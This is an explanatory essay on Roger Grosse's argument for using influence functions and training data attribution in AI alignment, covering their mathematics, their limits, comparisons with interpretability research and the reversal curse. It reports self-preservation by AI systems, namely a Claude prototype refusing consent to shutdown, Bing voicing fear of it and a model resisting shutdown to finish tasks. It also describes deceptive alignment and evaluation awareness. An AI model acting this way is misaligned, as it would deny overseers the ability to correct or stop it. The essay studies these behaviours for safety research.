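# Roger Grosse's case for training data attribution in AI alignment and interpretability

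## Grosse's argument for studying models through their training data

Training data attribution methods estimate how much particular training examples contributed to a model's behavior. Roger Grosse, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto who also works at the AI company Anthropic, argues that these methods can help explain why large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Anthropic's Claude, produce the text they do. Grosse wants such explanations to help with alignment, the effort to make AI systems act according to human values.

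The main example comes from Grosse's talk *Studying LLM Generalization through Influence Functions* (2023). A user told an early prototype of Claude that the experiment was over and it was time to shut the assistant down, then asked for its consent. The assistant's reply began "That is unfortunate news." It then said "I would prefer to continue existing and learning," and then "I do not consent to being shut down." The paper behind the talk, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* (Grosse, Bae and colleagues, 2023), gives a slightly longer version, in which the assistant grants that its existence depends on the experiment continuing but still refuses.

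A model could come to write these same words in several ways. It might have copied them, or pieced them together, from text in its training data. It might have learned from stories and essays how a machine facing shutdown talks, and played that character. Or it might have had something like a goal of its own and reasoned that refusing would serve that goal.

Grosse does not think this prototype could have done anything to prevent its shutdown. What it wrote still matters because a model's own output becomes part of the text it continues from. A wish to survive expressed early in a chain of reasoning can influence what comes much later, when the model may be able to act. The cause of such a statement matters too. Microsoft's Bing chatbot once told a journalist that it was afraid of being shut down. In an interview with University of Toronto Magazine, Grosse suggested that it was probably emulating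 something in its training data, such as science fiction. If part of the training procedure had instead rewarded self-preservation and produced a survival instinct, he said, "that would be much more concerning."

### Why Grosse works on alignment

For most of his career, Grosse studied how neural networks learn, to make training faster and its results more reliable. He turned to alignment as he came to think that very powerful AI was closer than he had assumed. He told the magazine that he had more or less accepted the arguments that such AI would probably end badly, "but I thought that was far away." As late as 2019, he would have said that deep learning could do many amazing things but could not reason. He now writes on his homepage that, given how fast AI is progressing, robust alignment "seems like the most important thing we can be working on now."

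Grosse described his underlying worry in an earlier statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Roger Grosse* page, from when he was an assistant professor. People had built dangerous technologies before, he wrote, but never one that pursued long-term aims of its own, which might conflict with what people want. He thought machines smarter than humans were likely within a few decades, and that preparing early was the only hope of a good outcome. The research plans in that statement do not mention training data. They include getting networks to give answers that are easy to check, working out when a trained network starts to pursue its own objective, and, more generally, developing "better tools for understanding neural networks."

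Grosse joined Anthropic's alignment team in 2022, according to the biography for his April 2024 Stanford talk, *Challenges in Scalable Training Data Attribution*. He was on sabbatical at the time. On the University of Toronto's *What Now?* podcast, he called building AI systems while investigating their safety a "difficult needle to thread."

Grosse won a fellowship in 2024 for a project on showing that very capable AI systems are safe. According to Schmidt Sciences' *Roger Grosse*, developers will have to demonstrate this safety but lack the algorithms to do so. Grosse proposed to work on ways to determine which properties of a model changed as a result of a given stage of training, and ways to find rare behaviors, such as carrying out a malign plan, or at least set an upper bound on their probability. Attribution bears most directly on the first problem. The first research question listed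 on his homepage is also about attribution, asking how to find the training examples responsible for a surprising behavior "so that we can then investigate the detailed mechanisms." The list also includes strategic deception, getting reliable information out of untrusted models, and removing dangerous knowledge from trained ones.

### The argument

A language model learns in two broad stages. In pretraining, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts the model's parameters (the billions of numbers that determine its output) to make it better at predicting the next word in an enormous body of text. In fine-tuning, developers adjust the same parameters further, using data such as example conversations and human ratings, until the model behaves like an assistant.

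Attribution aims to determine how the parameters, and the probability of the assistant's refusal, would have changed if the training text had contained one more copy of a certain passage. Retraining the model with the passage added would answer this, but doing so for every passage of interest would be prohibitively expensive. Influence functions, which statisticians devised in the 1970s to find data points with an outsized effect on a result, estimate the answer from the model already trained.

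Trying a model on many prompts and watching what it does is the obvious way to study it, but Grosse and colleagues point out that any particular output "is consistent with many different pathways," from simple memorization to creative problem solving. Their extreme case is deceptive alignment, in which a model has different values from its developers but knows what a harmless assistant would say, and says it. They thought this very unlikely for the models of 2023, but hard to rule out directly. In the talk, Grosse added that such a model might be trying to persuade its testers that it has certain desires or lacks certain capabilities. More testing of the same kind may not expose such a model, because it can keep giving the answers a harmless assistant would give.

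One therefore has to look inside the model, which mechanistic interpretability tries to do by working out what its internal units and circuits compute. Grosse told his audience that it would be amazing if this worked, but called full understanding "a very, very ambitious goal." His reservation was easy to defend at the time. The field had explained small mechanisms such as induction heads, which copy patterns from earlier in a text, mostly in small or simplified models. Explaining a model's refusal to shut down would have meant reverse engineering a computation spread over billions of parameters.

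Attribution starts with a behavior in a model large enough to show it and finds the training passages that made the behavior more probable. Researchers can then use those passages to test explanations of what the model learned from them. If the assistant in the shutdown exchange spliced its refusal together from training text, the most influential passages should contain near-identical sentences. If it learned something more general, they should share a theme with the refusal but few of its words. The search found science fiction and a survival story, with no matching sentences.

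This part of the argument seems sound. A list of influential passages does help separate copying from imitation, but it is much less useful for detecting a goal. Grosse and colleagues reason that if the refusal had come from planning, passages about complex plans might appear near the top of the list. But they grant that a model could have learned to plan from many passages, each contributing too little to stand out. The list would presumably also fail to expose the deceptive model that motivates this work. That model too would have learned from stories and essays how harmless assistants talk, and finding those sources would not reveal what it was using them for.

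A second gap, which Grosse acknowledges, is that the 2023 work traced behavior only to pretraining text. In the talk he said that if language models ever "start scheming against us," the cause will probably be some unintended consequence of the fine-tuning objective. The more worrying explanation he gave the magazine, a training procedure that rewards self-preservation, would also most naturally operate in fine-tuning, where a search through pretraining text can't find it. The Stanford talk, four months later, presented a reformulation of attribution meant to cover training in several stages.

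### The Anthropic post

In August 2023, Anthropic presented the argument to a wider public in *Tracing model outputs to the training data*, a post that names no author. The post contrasts a "bottom-up" approach, which starts from individual units and small circuits, with a "top-down" one, which starts from observable behavior and works down to the neurons and circuits responsible. It claims that working top-down gives direct access to things like reasoning and role-playing, which appear only in large models, and adds that eventually "the two approaches should meet in the middle." The post then explains influence with the added-copy question, using the shutdown exchange as its first example, and reports that generalization grows more abstract as models get bigger.

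As a summary it is accurate, but it leaves out most of the warnings that the paper puts in its introduction. Of five limitations listed there, the post keeps one, the restriction to pretrained models. It drops these:

- Earlier studies had found influence functions for neural networks to be a poor match to the very what-if question that motivates them. The paper therefore treats them as estimating a related, more local quantity, and expects them to miss nonlinear events in training such as the formation of complex circuits.
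- The models, at up to 52 billion parameters, were far smaller than the best of the day.
- The calculation covered only one type of layer, the multilayer perceptrons, and left out the attention layers that move information between words.
- The search covered a fraction of the pretraining text, so it probably missed passages more influential than the ones it found.

The first omission matters most because a reader of the post will take an influence score as an estimate of what retraining would have done, and the researchers had specific reasons to doubt that it is one. The post also omits a complication noted in one of the paper's footnotes. The assistant that refused to shut down was a fine-tuned model, but the influence calculations used pretrained models. The search therefore explains only why a pretrained model would assign a high probability to such a refusal, not whether fine-tuning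 made the assistant more or less likely to refuse.

### What the bottom-up approach can do

Mechanistic interpretability has advanced a lot since Grosse called it very, very ambitious, and it can now show some things that attribution can't. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gives an example in his 2025 essay *The Urgency of Interpretability*, in which a model is asked for the capital of the state containing Dallas. Researchers can identify features, which are patterns of internal activity that represent concepts, and trace how one activates another. The "Dallas" feature activates a "Texas" feature, which together with "capital" leads to "Austin." Attribution might find passages that make "Austin" a more probable answer, but it wouldn't establish that the model identified Texas as an intermediate step. Researchers can also amplify a feature to see what it does. When Anthropic amplified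 a Golden Gate Bridge feature, the model brought up the bridge in unrelated conversations. This kind of experiment tests the model directly, whereas an influence score predicts the result of a training run that nobody carries out.

The contrast is even sharper for deception. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained a system to translate a model's internal activity into ordinary English. Before the release of Claude Opus 4.6, they used it to find cases in which the model internally treated a situation as an evaluation without mentioning this in its output. This is close to what a tester worried about deceptive alignment would want to know, and no list of training passages can supply it because it concerns the model's state as it answers. In a separate test, AI agents with this tool could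 successfully investigate a deliberately misaligned model even without its training data. This is a considerable practical advantage for outside auditors, who seldom have that data.

Still, the effort to fully reverse-engineer models has fared about as Grosse expected. Amodei reported that Anthropic had found over 30 million features in a medium-sized model, though even a small one might contain a billion or more concepts. Anthropic had also found only a small number of circuits, by hand, out of what are probably millions. Amodei nonetheless set the company a target of interpretability that can "reliably detect most model problems" by 2027. Neel Nanda, who runs the mechanistic interpretability team at Google DeepMind, was more pessimistic in a July 2025 interview with Wiblin. He no longer saw a path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking, though he still expected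 the field to be one useful safeguard among several. That December, *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, by Smith, Nanda and six others, announced that Nanda's team had moved from ambitious reverse engineering to problems of direct practical use. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, describes a similar shift at Anthropic, from trying to fully understand models' mechanisms to safety work likely to prove useful within 18 months.

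Some researchers remain more ambitious. In *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*, a 2026 essay from the interpretability company Goodfire, Nick Cammarata proposes, as a working hypothesis, that researchers misread early evidence that networks were hopelessly tangled, and that most neurons are understandable even in very large models. Shone and Dunlap (2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, compared each neuron of a fine-tuned model with its counterpart before fine-tuning, and found that this helps an auditor uncover hidden behaviors. Grosse's fellowship project addresses a similar question about what a stage of training changed, but Shone and Dunlap approach it from the model's weights, without tracing anything to individual training examples.

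Nanda's interview also includes a case that challenges the first step of the argument, the claim that a model's outputs do little to settle which explanation of its behavior is right. His team investigated a model that resisted being shut down when it had a set of math problems to finish. A colleague read the model's written reasoning, which treated shutdown as an obstacle to completing the task. The team then changed the prompt to say that allowing shutdown mattered more than finishing, and the resistance fell to zero. They did not need to examine training data or circuits. One output may fit many explanations, but a series of well-chosen prompts can eliminate some of them, and Grosse's argument would be stronger if it allowed for this.

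How far that helps depends on whether models keep writing down their reasoning. The Claude prototype wrote none when it refused. Lindsey reports that Claude Mythos 5.2 is much better than earlier Claude models at solving problems without putting its reasoning into words, and argues that the prospect of such silent reasoning makes it urgent to read internal activity directly. Grosse uses the same worry to argue for attribution. The abstract for his Cambridge talk in March, *Efficient Retrieval of Influential LLM Training Examples* (2026), presents tracing outputs to training examples as a way to see into models' "opaque reasoning" and to understand subtle changes of persona. His current projects, according to MATS's *Roger Grosse*, include emergent misalignment, in which fine-tuning on a narrow set of bad examples leads to broadly harmful behavior.

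Researchers have also begun to combine the two approaches. *Concept Influence* (Kowal, Paulo and colleagues, 2026), for instance, uses interpretability to improve attribution. A more basic difficulty remains. Grosse concedes in his Cambridge abstract that an attribution method that is both accurate and able to handle large models "has remained an elusive goal."

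## How influence functions estimate the effect of a training example

Suppose a training set contains N passages, and training has found the parameters θ that make the average loss as small as possible. (Loss measures how badly a model predicts a passage. For a language model it is minus the log-probability of the passage.) Now give one passage, z, a little extra weight ε. The best parameters shift slightly, to

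θ(ε) = the θ that minimizes (1/N) Σᵢ L(zᵢ, θ) + ε L(z, θ)

Setting ε to 1/N amounts to adding one more copy of z, and setting it to −1/N amounts to removing z. Finding θ(ε) exactly would require retraining, so an influence function approximates it linearly, using its slope at ε = 0.

The slope takes one step of calculus. At a minimum the gradient of the whole expression is zero, and it has to stay zero as ε changes. Differentiating that condition gives

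dθ/dε = −H⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

Here ∇L(z, θ) is the gradient of the loss on z, which lists how fast that loss changes with each parameter. H is the Hessian, the matrix of second derivatives of the average loss, which describes how sharply the average loss curves in each direction. For a gradient of the same size, an extra copy of z moves the parameters much less in a sharply curved direction than in a flat one, because moving in the sharply curved direction raises the loss on the rest of the training data faster.

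A shift in billions of parameters means little to a reader, so the last step turns it into a change in something measurable. Grosse and colleagues use f, the log-probability of a query's completion given its prompt. For the shutdown exchange, f is the log-probability of the refusal given the user's request for consent. The chain rule then gives the formula they compute:

influence of z = −∇f(θ)ᵀ (G + λI)⁻¹ ∇L(z, θ)

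In this formula, θ stands for the parameters at the end of training, and ᵀ turns the gradient of f into a row, so the product is a single number. G, the Gauss-Newton Hessian, approximates H by treating the network's outputs as a linear function of its parameters. I is the identity matrix, and λ, the damping term, is a small positive number. The formula has a minus sign because a lower loss means a higher log-probability. Multiplying the result by 1/N gives the predicted change in f from one added copy. A change of 1 in f would multiply the completion's probability by e, or about 2.7.

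A two-parameter case shows what the matrix does. Suppose G + λI is diag(10, 1), so the loss curves ten times as sharply along the first parameter as along the second, and suppose the query's gradient is (2, 1). We omit the factor 1/N and write the training gradients as gradients of log-probability, which absorbs the minus sign.

| Training example | Gradient | Plain dot product with the query | With the curvature correction |
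|---|---|---|---|
| A | (3, 0) | 2 × 3 = 6 | 6 / 10 = 0.6 |
| B | (0, 2) | 1 × 2 = 2 | 2 / 1 = 2 |

Example A ranks first by the plain dot product, but B ranks first after the correction, because A's gradient falls mostly on a parameter that the other data tightly constrains.

### A more local question

The derivation assumes that there is a single best θ and that training reached it. Both assumptions fail for large networks. Many parameter settings fit the data equally well, so H may have no inverse, and developers usually stop training before the loss reaches a minimum. In 2022 Juhan Bae, Grosse and three co-authors traced most of the error in influence functions to these two problems and proposed a different target, the proximal Bregman response function (PBRF).

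The PBRF starts from the parameters that training produced, whether or not they converged. The new parameters minimize the sum of three terms: the loss on z times ε, a measure of how far the model's outputs on the training data have moved, and (λ/2) times the squared distance between the new and old parameters. Differentiating the new parameters with respect to ε at ε = 0 gives the formula above, with G + λI in place of H. G never has negative curvature, so adding λI with λ > 0 makes it invertible.

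This makes the formula well defined, but it also changes what a score means. The PBRF describes a finished model nudged to fit one more passage while otherwise behaving as before. That model could easily differ from one trained with the passage from the start when a circuit such as an induction head forms, because several weight matrices then have to change together, and a method that treats the network as linear can't represent that.

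### Making the calculation affordable

For a model with 52 billion parameters, G has 52 billion rows and 52 billion columns, which makes it too large to store, let alone invert. Earlier researchers mostly used LiSSA, an iterative method that approximates the product of the inverse matrix and a gradient. LiSSA can need thousands of steps, each requiring at least as much computation as a gradient, and it has to start again for every query.

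Grosse and colleagues instead used EK-FAC, which is based on K-FAC. James Martens and Grosse published K-FAC in 2015 as an optimization method that uses curvature to choose better training steps. It ignores interactions between layers, so G splits into one block per layer. Within each layer, it assumes that the incoming activations are statistically independent of the gradients at the layer's outputs. Each block then factors into two much smaller matrices, and inverting the block only requires inverting those. For a layer with 1,000 inputs and 4,000 outputs, the full block would have 16 trillion entries, while the two factors have 17 million in total.

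EK-FAC, a 2018 refinement of K-FAC by Thomas George and colleagues, keeps K-FAC's directions but measures the curvature along each one directly from gradients. This helps with language models, where the gradient for a passage is a sum over correlated tokens (words or pieces of words). K-FAC's factors leave out these correlations, but the direct measurements capture at least part of them. Researchers fit EK-FAC once per model. Each new query then needs only some matrix multiplications, and the result can be reused for every training passage.

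The remaining problem is searching the training data. Scoring a passage requires its gradient, and computing gradients for an entire pretraining corpus costs about as much as pretraining, which meant millions of dollars for the models of 2023. Doing this separately for every query was infeasible.

The first remedy was TF-IDF filtering, a standard search technique that scores documents by the words they share with a query and gives rare words more weight. The researchers kept the 10,000 best matches for each query and computed influence only for those. This took little compute, but it biased the search against documents they wanted to find, those that influenced the model but shared few words with the query. If a model had learned to refuse shutdown from a story with none of the query's words, the filter would have discarded that story before anyone computed its influence. When two queries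 produced different lists, the difference might also have come from the filter rather than the model.

Query batching avoids the filter. A training passage's gradient is the same for every query, so the researchers computed it once and compared it with dozens of queries. This required keeping all the query gradients in memory, where only a handful would fit at full size. They therefore stored a rank-32 approximation of each gradient matrix, a sum of 32 column-times-row products, which hardly changed the scores. They could then scan at least 10 million unfiltered passages of 512 tokens each, or roughly 5 billion tokens. They estimated that, for most queries, scanning about 5 million passages would be enough to find ten as influential as the filter's top ten.

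### Checks against the PBRF

To check these shortcuts, Grosse and colleagues optimized the PBRF objective directly and measured how well the results correlated with their estimates, using 500 training points in each test. They did this for small networks trained on standard regression and image datasets, and for an 810-million-parameter language model on five queries, including the shutdown exchange. For the language model, they could only approximate the PBRF itself, by running many optimization steps.

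EK-FAC agreed with the PBRF about as well as LiSSA did and was orders of magnitude faster when there were several queries. Both did better than plain dot products of gradients. In the language model, the passages that plain dot products ranked highest were not noticeably related to the query.

The curvature correction therefore matters in practice, at least for reproducing the PBRF. But the test only shows that EK-FAC roughly matches the PBRF in a model about one sixty-fourth the size of the largest one in the paper. It doesn't show that the PBRF predicts the result of retraining, a question the paper explicitly leaves open.

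### Poor results on fine-tuned models

Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024) concluded in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?* that they mostly don't. In one experiment, they fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2 chat model on a mixture of harmful and harmless examples, then checked whether influence methods would trace a harmful answer to a harmful example. When half the data was harmful, the methods succeeded more than 90% of the time. When 8% was harmful, they succeeded only 0.1% to 7.3% of the time, which is worse than picking an example at random. A far simpler method, which compares the model's internal representations of two texts, still succeeded 97.7% of the time.

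The paper offers three explanations:

- The damping term swamps the curvature. Li and colleagues used LoRA, a form of fine-tuning that trains a small set of added parameters, and argue that the loss then has almost no curvature in most directions. The inverse matrix is close to a multiple of the identity, and the correction does next to nothing.
- It is unclear when fine-tuning has converged, and the gradients at an arbitrary stopping point may be unreliable.
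- Changes in parameters need not match changes in behavior. Fine-tuning on harmless data and on harmful data moved Llama 2's parameters equally far. The success rate of harmful requests changed by 0.24 percentage points in the first case and by about 91 in the second.

The PBRF answers the second objection, since it doesn't require convergence, but not the first, since a well-defined target is of little use if the approximation to it is inaccurate. However, Li and colleagues tested LiSSA and a method called DataInf on LoRA parameters, not EK-FAC on pretrained weights, where the correction clearly had an effect.

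The third objection seems mistaken as a criticism of the formula. An influence score measures how far the parameters move in directions that affect the query, not how far they move overall, so two shifts of equal length can score very differently. One could still worry that no linear estimate can predict a large change in behavior. The PBRF doesn't resolve that worry, because it is local by design.

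Li and colleagues' measure of accuracy is also questionable, because they mostly assumed that the influential examples must be in the same category as the query. A harmless answer in numbered steps might make a harmful answer in numbered steps more likely, and only retraining could show whether it does. Their stronger evidence comes from fine-tuning models on the examples each method selected. On two of three datasets, the examples chosen by comparing representations gave better results.

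### Tests against retraining

Researchers usually test an attribution method by removing a random part of the training data, retraining the model, and recording the new loss on a query. They repeat this for many subsets and compute the rank correlation between the actual losses and the ones the method predicted. A score of 1 means the method put the subsets in exactly the right order, and 0 means it did no better than chance.

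*Better Hessians Matter* (Hong, Mlodozeniec et al., 2025) applied this test to small networks that classify handwritten digits, with about 5,000 retrainings per setting. Closer approximations to the Hessian generally gave better predictions. The exact Hessian did at least as well as G, followed by G split into layers, then EK-FAC, then K-FAC. Replacing the Hessian with G accounted for about 72% of the total drop in prediction accuracy from the exact Hessian to K-FAC in networks trained only briefly, but about 5% after long training. If language models behave similarly, the linear approximation in G could make predictions substantially less accurate when training stops well short of convergence.

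Better approximations of curvature can recover some of the lost accuracy. ASTRA, a method Grosse co-developed in 2025, uses EK-FAC to speed up an iterative solver. According to Hong and colleagues, it improves accuracy across several kinds of network. But it still estimates influence from the model at the end of training. SOURCE, which Bae, Wu Lin, Jonathan Lorraine and Grosse introduced in 2024, instead approximates how an example's effect passes through the training steps, an approach called unrolling.

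*MAGIC* (Ilyas and Engstrom, 2025) does the unrolling exactly. The method replays a training run backward from the query and adds up, at each step, how much every example's weight affected the outcome. Ilyas and Engstrom compared it with two existing methods, one of them EK-FAC, by removing random 1% subsets of the data. For a small image classifier, MAGIC scored 0.96 and the existing methods about 0.25. For the fine-tuning of Gemma-2B, a language model with 2 billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97 and the existing methods did no better than chance.

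These numbers are striking, but the test favors MAGIC. Ilyas and Engstrom fixed the random starting parameters and the order of the data, so a method had to predict the outcome of one particular run, while older methods are designed to predict the average over many runs. MAGIC also needs three to five times as much compute for each query as training the model does, whereas the compute EK-FAC needs hardly grows as queries are added. Anyone studying dozens of behaviors in a large pretrained model is therefore unlikely to use MAGIC.

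MAGIC may not work over a whole pretraining run. In *MathaMAGICal*, Lee, Pokhrel and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch on web text and arithmetic. When they applied MAGIC to the full training of a model with 86 million parameters, the numbers overflowed and almost 45% of the attribution scores were unusable. Clipping the extreme values fixed the overflow, but MAGIC then scored only 0.17 and 0.22 in two runs. Over stretches of 100 training steps in a somewhat larger model, it scored between 0.86 and 0.99.

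Lee and colleagues also repeated the analysis with different random seeds, batch sizes and optimizers. The rankings of individual pieces of training text barely correlated from run to run (0.09 at most), but the kinds of text that mattered most, such as worked examples, stayed the same. This variation may explain part of MAGIC's advantage over methods that estimate an average across runs. If the pattern holds for EK-FAC and large models, which nobody has shown, the story at the top of the list for the shutdown refusal could be an accident of one training run. The list's theme, which Grosse's argument mainly relies on, would be more dependable.

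The choice of method matters too. Schoenegger and Roth (2026), in *On Representational and Functional Alignment of Training Data Attribution Methods*, compared 12 methods with one another on 35 fine-tuned models, without retraining. One of their five datasets came from DATE-LM, a 2025 benchmark for attribution methods. Rankings based on plain gradients had a negligible correlation with rankings based on curvature-corrected gradients. Yet the scores from one method often predicted which of two documents the other would rank higher. The prediction rule could reverse a method's order separately for each query, so most likely the two orders are similar for some queries and roughly opposite for others. Someone who reads only the top-ranked documents could therefore see different ones depending on the method.

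In *Under the Influence*, Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) ran the test closest to Grosse's use of the method. They trained small language models with and without the sentences that show a certain grammatical pattern or state a certain fact, then picked out the queries that a model got right only when it had seen those sentences. For these queries, they checked how many of the ten most influential sentences came from the set they had removed. K-FAC was the most consistent of the three influence methods they tried. For grammar, the best results ranged from 86% for phrases like "there are few cars" to 30% for reflexives such as "himself." A plain word-overlap search found the reflexives every time. For facts, no method did better than 35%.

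Many of the misses were still relevant, since "The boy hurt his knee" could plausibly help a model learn "the boy hurt himself." The results for facts were more troubling. In the model trained on Wikipedia, 66% of the sentences that K-FAC ranked in the top ten mentioned only one of the two things the fact connects, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Sindlinger and colleagues point out that a model may learn partly from such single mentions. Their models were tiny by current standards, and larger ones may give cleaner results. But on this evidence, a list of top passages mixes text the model learned from with a good deal of text that is merely related.

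## Telling copying from abstract generalization

Even a noisy list of influential passages is useful if it helps distinguish a model that copies from one that has learned something more general. According to Anthropic's post, near-identical passages suggest copying, while passages that share only a theme or a kind of reasoning suggest abstraction. A matching passage is good evidence of copying, but failing to find one is weak evidence of abstraction if the search was poor.

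Grosse and colleagues applied the rule to four pretrained models, with 810 million, 6.4 billion, 22 billion and 52 billion parameters. Their most consistent finding was that influential passages became more abstract as models got bigger.

### What changes with size

One query is a word problem in which Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the assistant works out step by step that she sold 72. For the smallest model, the researchers skipped five passages that merely repeated words such as "add." The next passage came from a lawsuit over an elevator accident and shared little else with the query than the word "clips," which there meant pieces of hardware. For the largest model, the top passage solved a trigonometry problem, and the second worked out the average number of friends in a group of four girls.

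The paper prints the second passage as its example, but the word "friends" appears in both texts, which makes the passage weaker evidence of abstract generalization than it seems. The trigonometry problem is better evidence because its main resemblance to the query is that both are worked solutions.

Other queries followed the same pattern. In one, a user talked the assistant into giving false answers, and it said that Justin Bieber was prime minister of Canada. The smallest model's top 50 passages all contained keywords from the answer, such as "Nickelback," while the largest model's included political satire, fake news and parodies. Another query was a fragment of code, with meaningless variable names, for binary search, which finds an item by repeatedly halving a sorted list. The smallest model's top passage repeated the letters A, B and C, while one of the largest model's top passages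 implemented binary search in a different programming language. Simple facts were an exception. For the statement that inflation is often measured using the Consumer Price Index, even the smallest model's top passages often contained that fact.

The translation test is more convincing than any of these. The researchers took the ten English passages with the most influence on the shutdown exchange, translated the exchange into Korean and Turkish, and measured the influence of the same passages on the translations. They did the same for a sentence saying that water is composed of hydrogen and oxygen. In the smallest model, the English passages had almost no influence on the translations, but their influence grew with model size. Grosse said in his talk that in the largest model the influence was "just as strong" across languages as within English, which is a stronger claim than the paper makes.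 Even the paper's weaker finding is hard to explain by word matching, because an English story and a Korean sentence have almost no words in common.

The test also doesn't require anyone to judge whether two texts share a theme, while most of the other evidence does. Grosse and colleagues had crowdworkers read the top passages for seven queries, and the workers found most of the passages relevant. But they saw only influential passages, so we don't know how often they would have found a connection to a randomly chosen one.

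The researchers also set aside passages as spurious when nearly all of their influence, which the method divides among tokens, fell on a few tokens. These passages often looked irrelevant, but the researchers said they didn't know whether the cause was an error in the algorithm or a genuine pattern of influence. Excluding them could make a model look more abstract than it is, since shallow learning would produce matches on a few words. But this probably doesn't explain the trend, because the researchers used the same cutoff for every model and the small ones still looked shallow.

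### How many passages contribute

Grosse didn't know beforehand whether a few passages would dominate or every passage would contribute a little, and the result fell somewhere in between. At the high end, influence scores roughly follow a power law, which means that each doubling of the score cuts the number of passages reaching it by the same factor. Very influential passages are rare, but much more common than they would be under a bell curve. In the 22-billion-parameter model, the top 1% of passages accounted for 12% to 52% of all positive influence, depending on the query. Grosse and colleagues call this a crude measure because it ignores passages that made the answer less likely.

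Even the highest-scoring passages have little effect individually. Under the paper's interpretation of the scores, adding one more copy of a passage scoring 0.1 to the training data multiplies the completion's probability by e^0.1, or about 1.105. In the eight queries plotted for the largest model, scores above 0.1 were rare and none exceeded 1. If a model gives a long answer a log-probability of −50, one more copy of a passage scoring 0.1 raises it only to −49.9.

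This makes it unlikely that the answers came from one or two sources. It doesn't rule out memorization, because a model can memorize a sentence from thousands of copies that each add very little.

### The test with famous passages

Grosse and colleagues checked many of the assistant's answers for sentences copied from training passages and paragraphs that followed the same flow of ideas. They found no clear cases apart from famous quotations and responses to prompts designed to elicit memorized text. To check that their method could detect copying, they tested it on six famous passages that the assistant could complete, including part of the Gettysburg Address and the first sentence of *Anna Karenina*. For every passage and every model size, the top 100 results all contained near-identical text.

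The scores, however, varied widely, so copying has to be identified from a match's content rather than its score. The best match for the Gettysburg Address scored 0.452 in the largest model, and the best match for Tolstoy's sentence scored 0.009, even though it quoted the sentence exactly. The irrelevant elevator lawsuit scored 0.411 in the smallest model.

Tolstoy's score was probably low because the log-probability had almost no room to rise. It can't go above zero. If a model already gives the rest of the sentence a probability of 99%, the log-probability is about −0.01, so extra copies can add at most about 0.01. Text that a model already predicts almost perfectly may therefore get some of the lowest scores. Comparing scores between models is risky for the same reason. The top passage shown for the Bieber answer scored 2.570 in the smallest model and 0.096 in the largest, perhaps because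 the smallest model gave the answer a much lower probability to begin with.

A more serious limitation of the test is that famous passages occur many times in the training data. A scan of 10 million passages will almost certainly include some copies of the Gettysburg Address, but it could easily miss a blog post that occurs once. For ordinary answers, the researchers relied mainly on the word-overlap filter, which is better at finding a rare source despite its bias toward shared words. They acknowledge that subtler memorization remains possible. Grosse wants to search the entire training set. If Claude solved a programming problem and the search found no similar example, one could then conclude that Claude was probably "doing something more creative."

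### Where in the network the influence falls

Each score is a sum of contributions from different layers. Averaged over 50 queries, these contributions were about equal throughout the largest model. Individual queries looked quite different:

- For memorized quotations and simple facts, influence was concentrated in the upper layers, which are closest to the output.
- For arithmetic, code and translation, it was concentrated in the middle layers.

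Restricting the calculation to some of the layers changed which passages ranked highest. For the inflation query, the top passages for the upper and lower layers both contained the phrase "Consumer Price Index." The top passage for the middle layers discussed trade deficits, personal income and consumer confidence without using the phrase.

This gives researchers a second clue to whether a model is copying. It also suggests that earlier studies, which often computed influence only for the last layer to save time, would have detected mostly matches in wording. But the calculation left out the attention layers, so it can't show how much they contribute to either pattern.

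### Word order and the reversal curse

The researchers also noticed that the most influential training passages for the query "The first President of the United States was George Washington" consistently mentioned the office before the name. That might just be the more common order in the training data, so they ran a test with the invented fact that the first President of the Republic of Astrobia was Zorald Pfaff. They wrote various training sentences about Pfaff and computed how much each would influence the query.

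Rewording the sentence made little difference as long as the name came after the office. Removing the name reduced the influence to almost nothing. Putting the name first reduced it considerably, and the words "Zorald Pfaff" alone had as much influence as the whole reversed sentence, so the remaining influence had nothing to do with the presidency. Order also mattered for translation. One English passage followed by its Mandarin translation had an influence score of 0.116 on an English-to-Mandarin query. With the two languages swapped, the score was 0.030, not far above the 0.020 for the Mandarin text alone.

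Grosse and colleagues suggest a mechanism in which a model processes words it has already read from its lower layers upward, but forms its detailed predictions of the next word in its upper layers. Training on "Zorald Pfaff was the first President" changes how the lower layers represent Pfaff and how the upper layers predict the office. To answer the query, the model needs its lower layers to represent the office and its upper layers to predict Pfaff.

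This implies that a model trained on a fact in one order should be unable to recall it in the other. The researchers cautioned that real training might still manage it, through nonlinear changes that influence functions miss. Berglund, Tong and colleagues (2023) found in *The Reversal Curse* that it doesn't. They fine-tuned GPT-3 on invented facts, such as who composed a nonexistent piece of music. When the training sentences gave the description first, the largest model could supply the name from the description 96.7% of the time, but the description from the name only 0.1% of the time. When the training sentences gave the name first, the model, given the description, assigned the right name no higher probability than a random one. Larger models, paraphrases and extra examples in both orders did not help. The models could reverse a fact when it was in the prompt.

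Grosse called this "an experimental validation" of what the influence scores had suggested. It is probably the best evidence that influence functions can predict what training will do, at least for a simple and dramatic effect. The agreement is more impressive because Berglund and colleagues had not set out to test the prediction. Some of them had come across the effect during a separate project. They cite work by Allen-Zhu and Li, who saw the same failure in models trained from scratch on synthetic data, so the effect does not seem to be limited to fine-tuning on short invented sentences.

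Larger models and more data have not obviously solved the problem. Berglund and colleagues found that GPT-4 named a celebrity's parent 79% of the time but, given the parent, named the celebrity only 33% of the time. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues report in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* (2024) that the failure persists even with trillions of training tokens, because so many facts are rare. Training on reversed text as well, with names kept intact, helped a great deal. *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) attributes the failure partly to the training objective. These results don't settle how the models of 2026 behave, and a newer model might answer reversed questions correctly simply because it has seen more facts in both orders.

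The reversal curse also complicates the claim that bigger models generalize more abstractly. The largest model in the 2023 study could connect an English story with a Korean sentence, but its influence scores show almost no transfer from "Pfaff was the first President" to "the first President was Pfaff," which most people would consider far easier.

### Later studies of reasoning and facts

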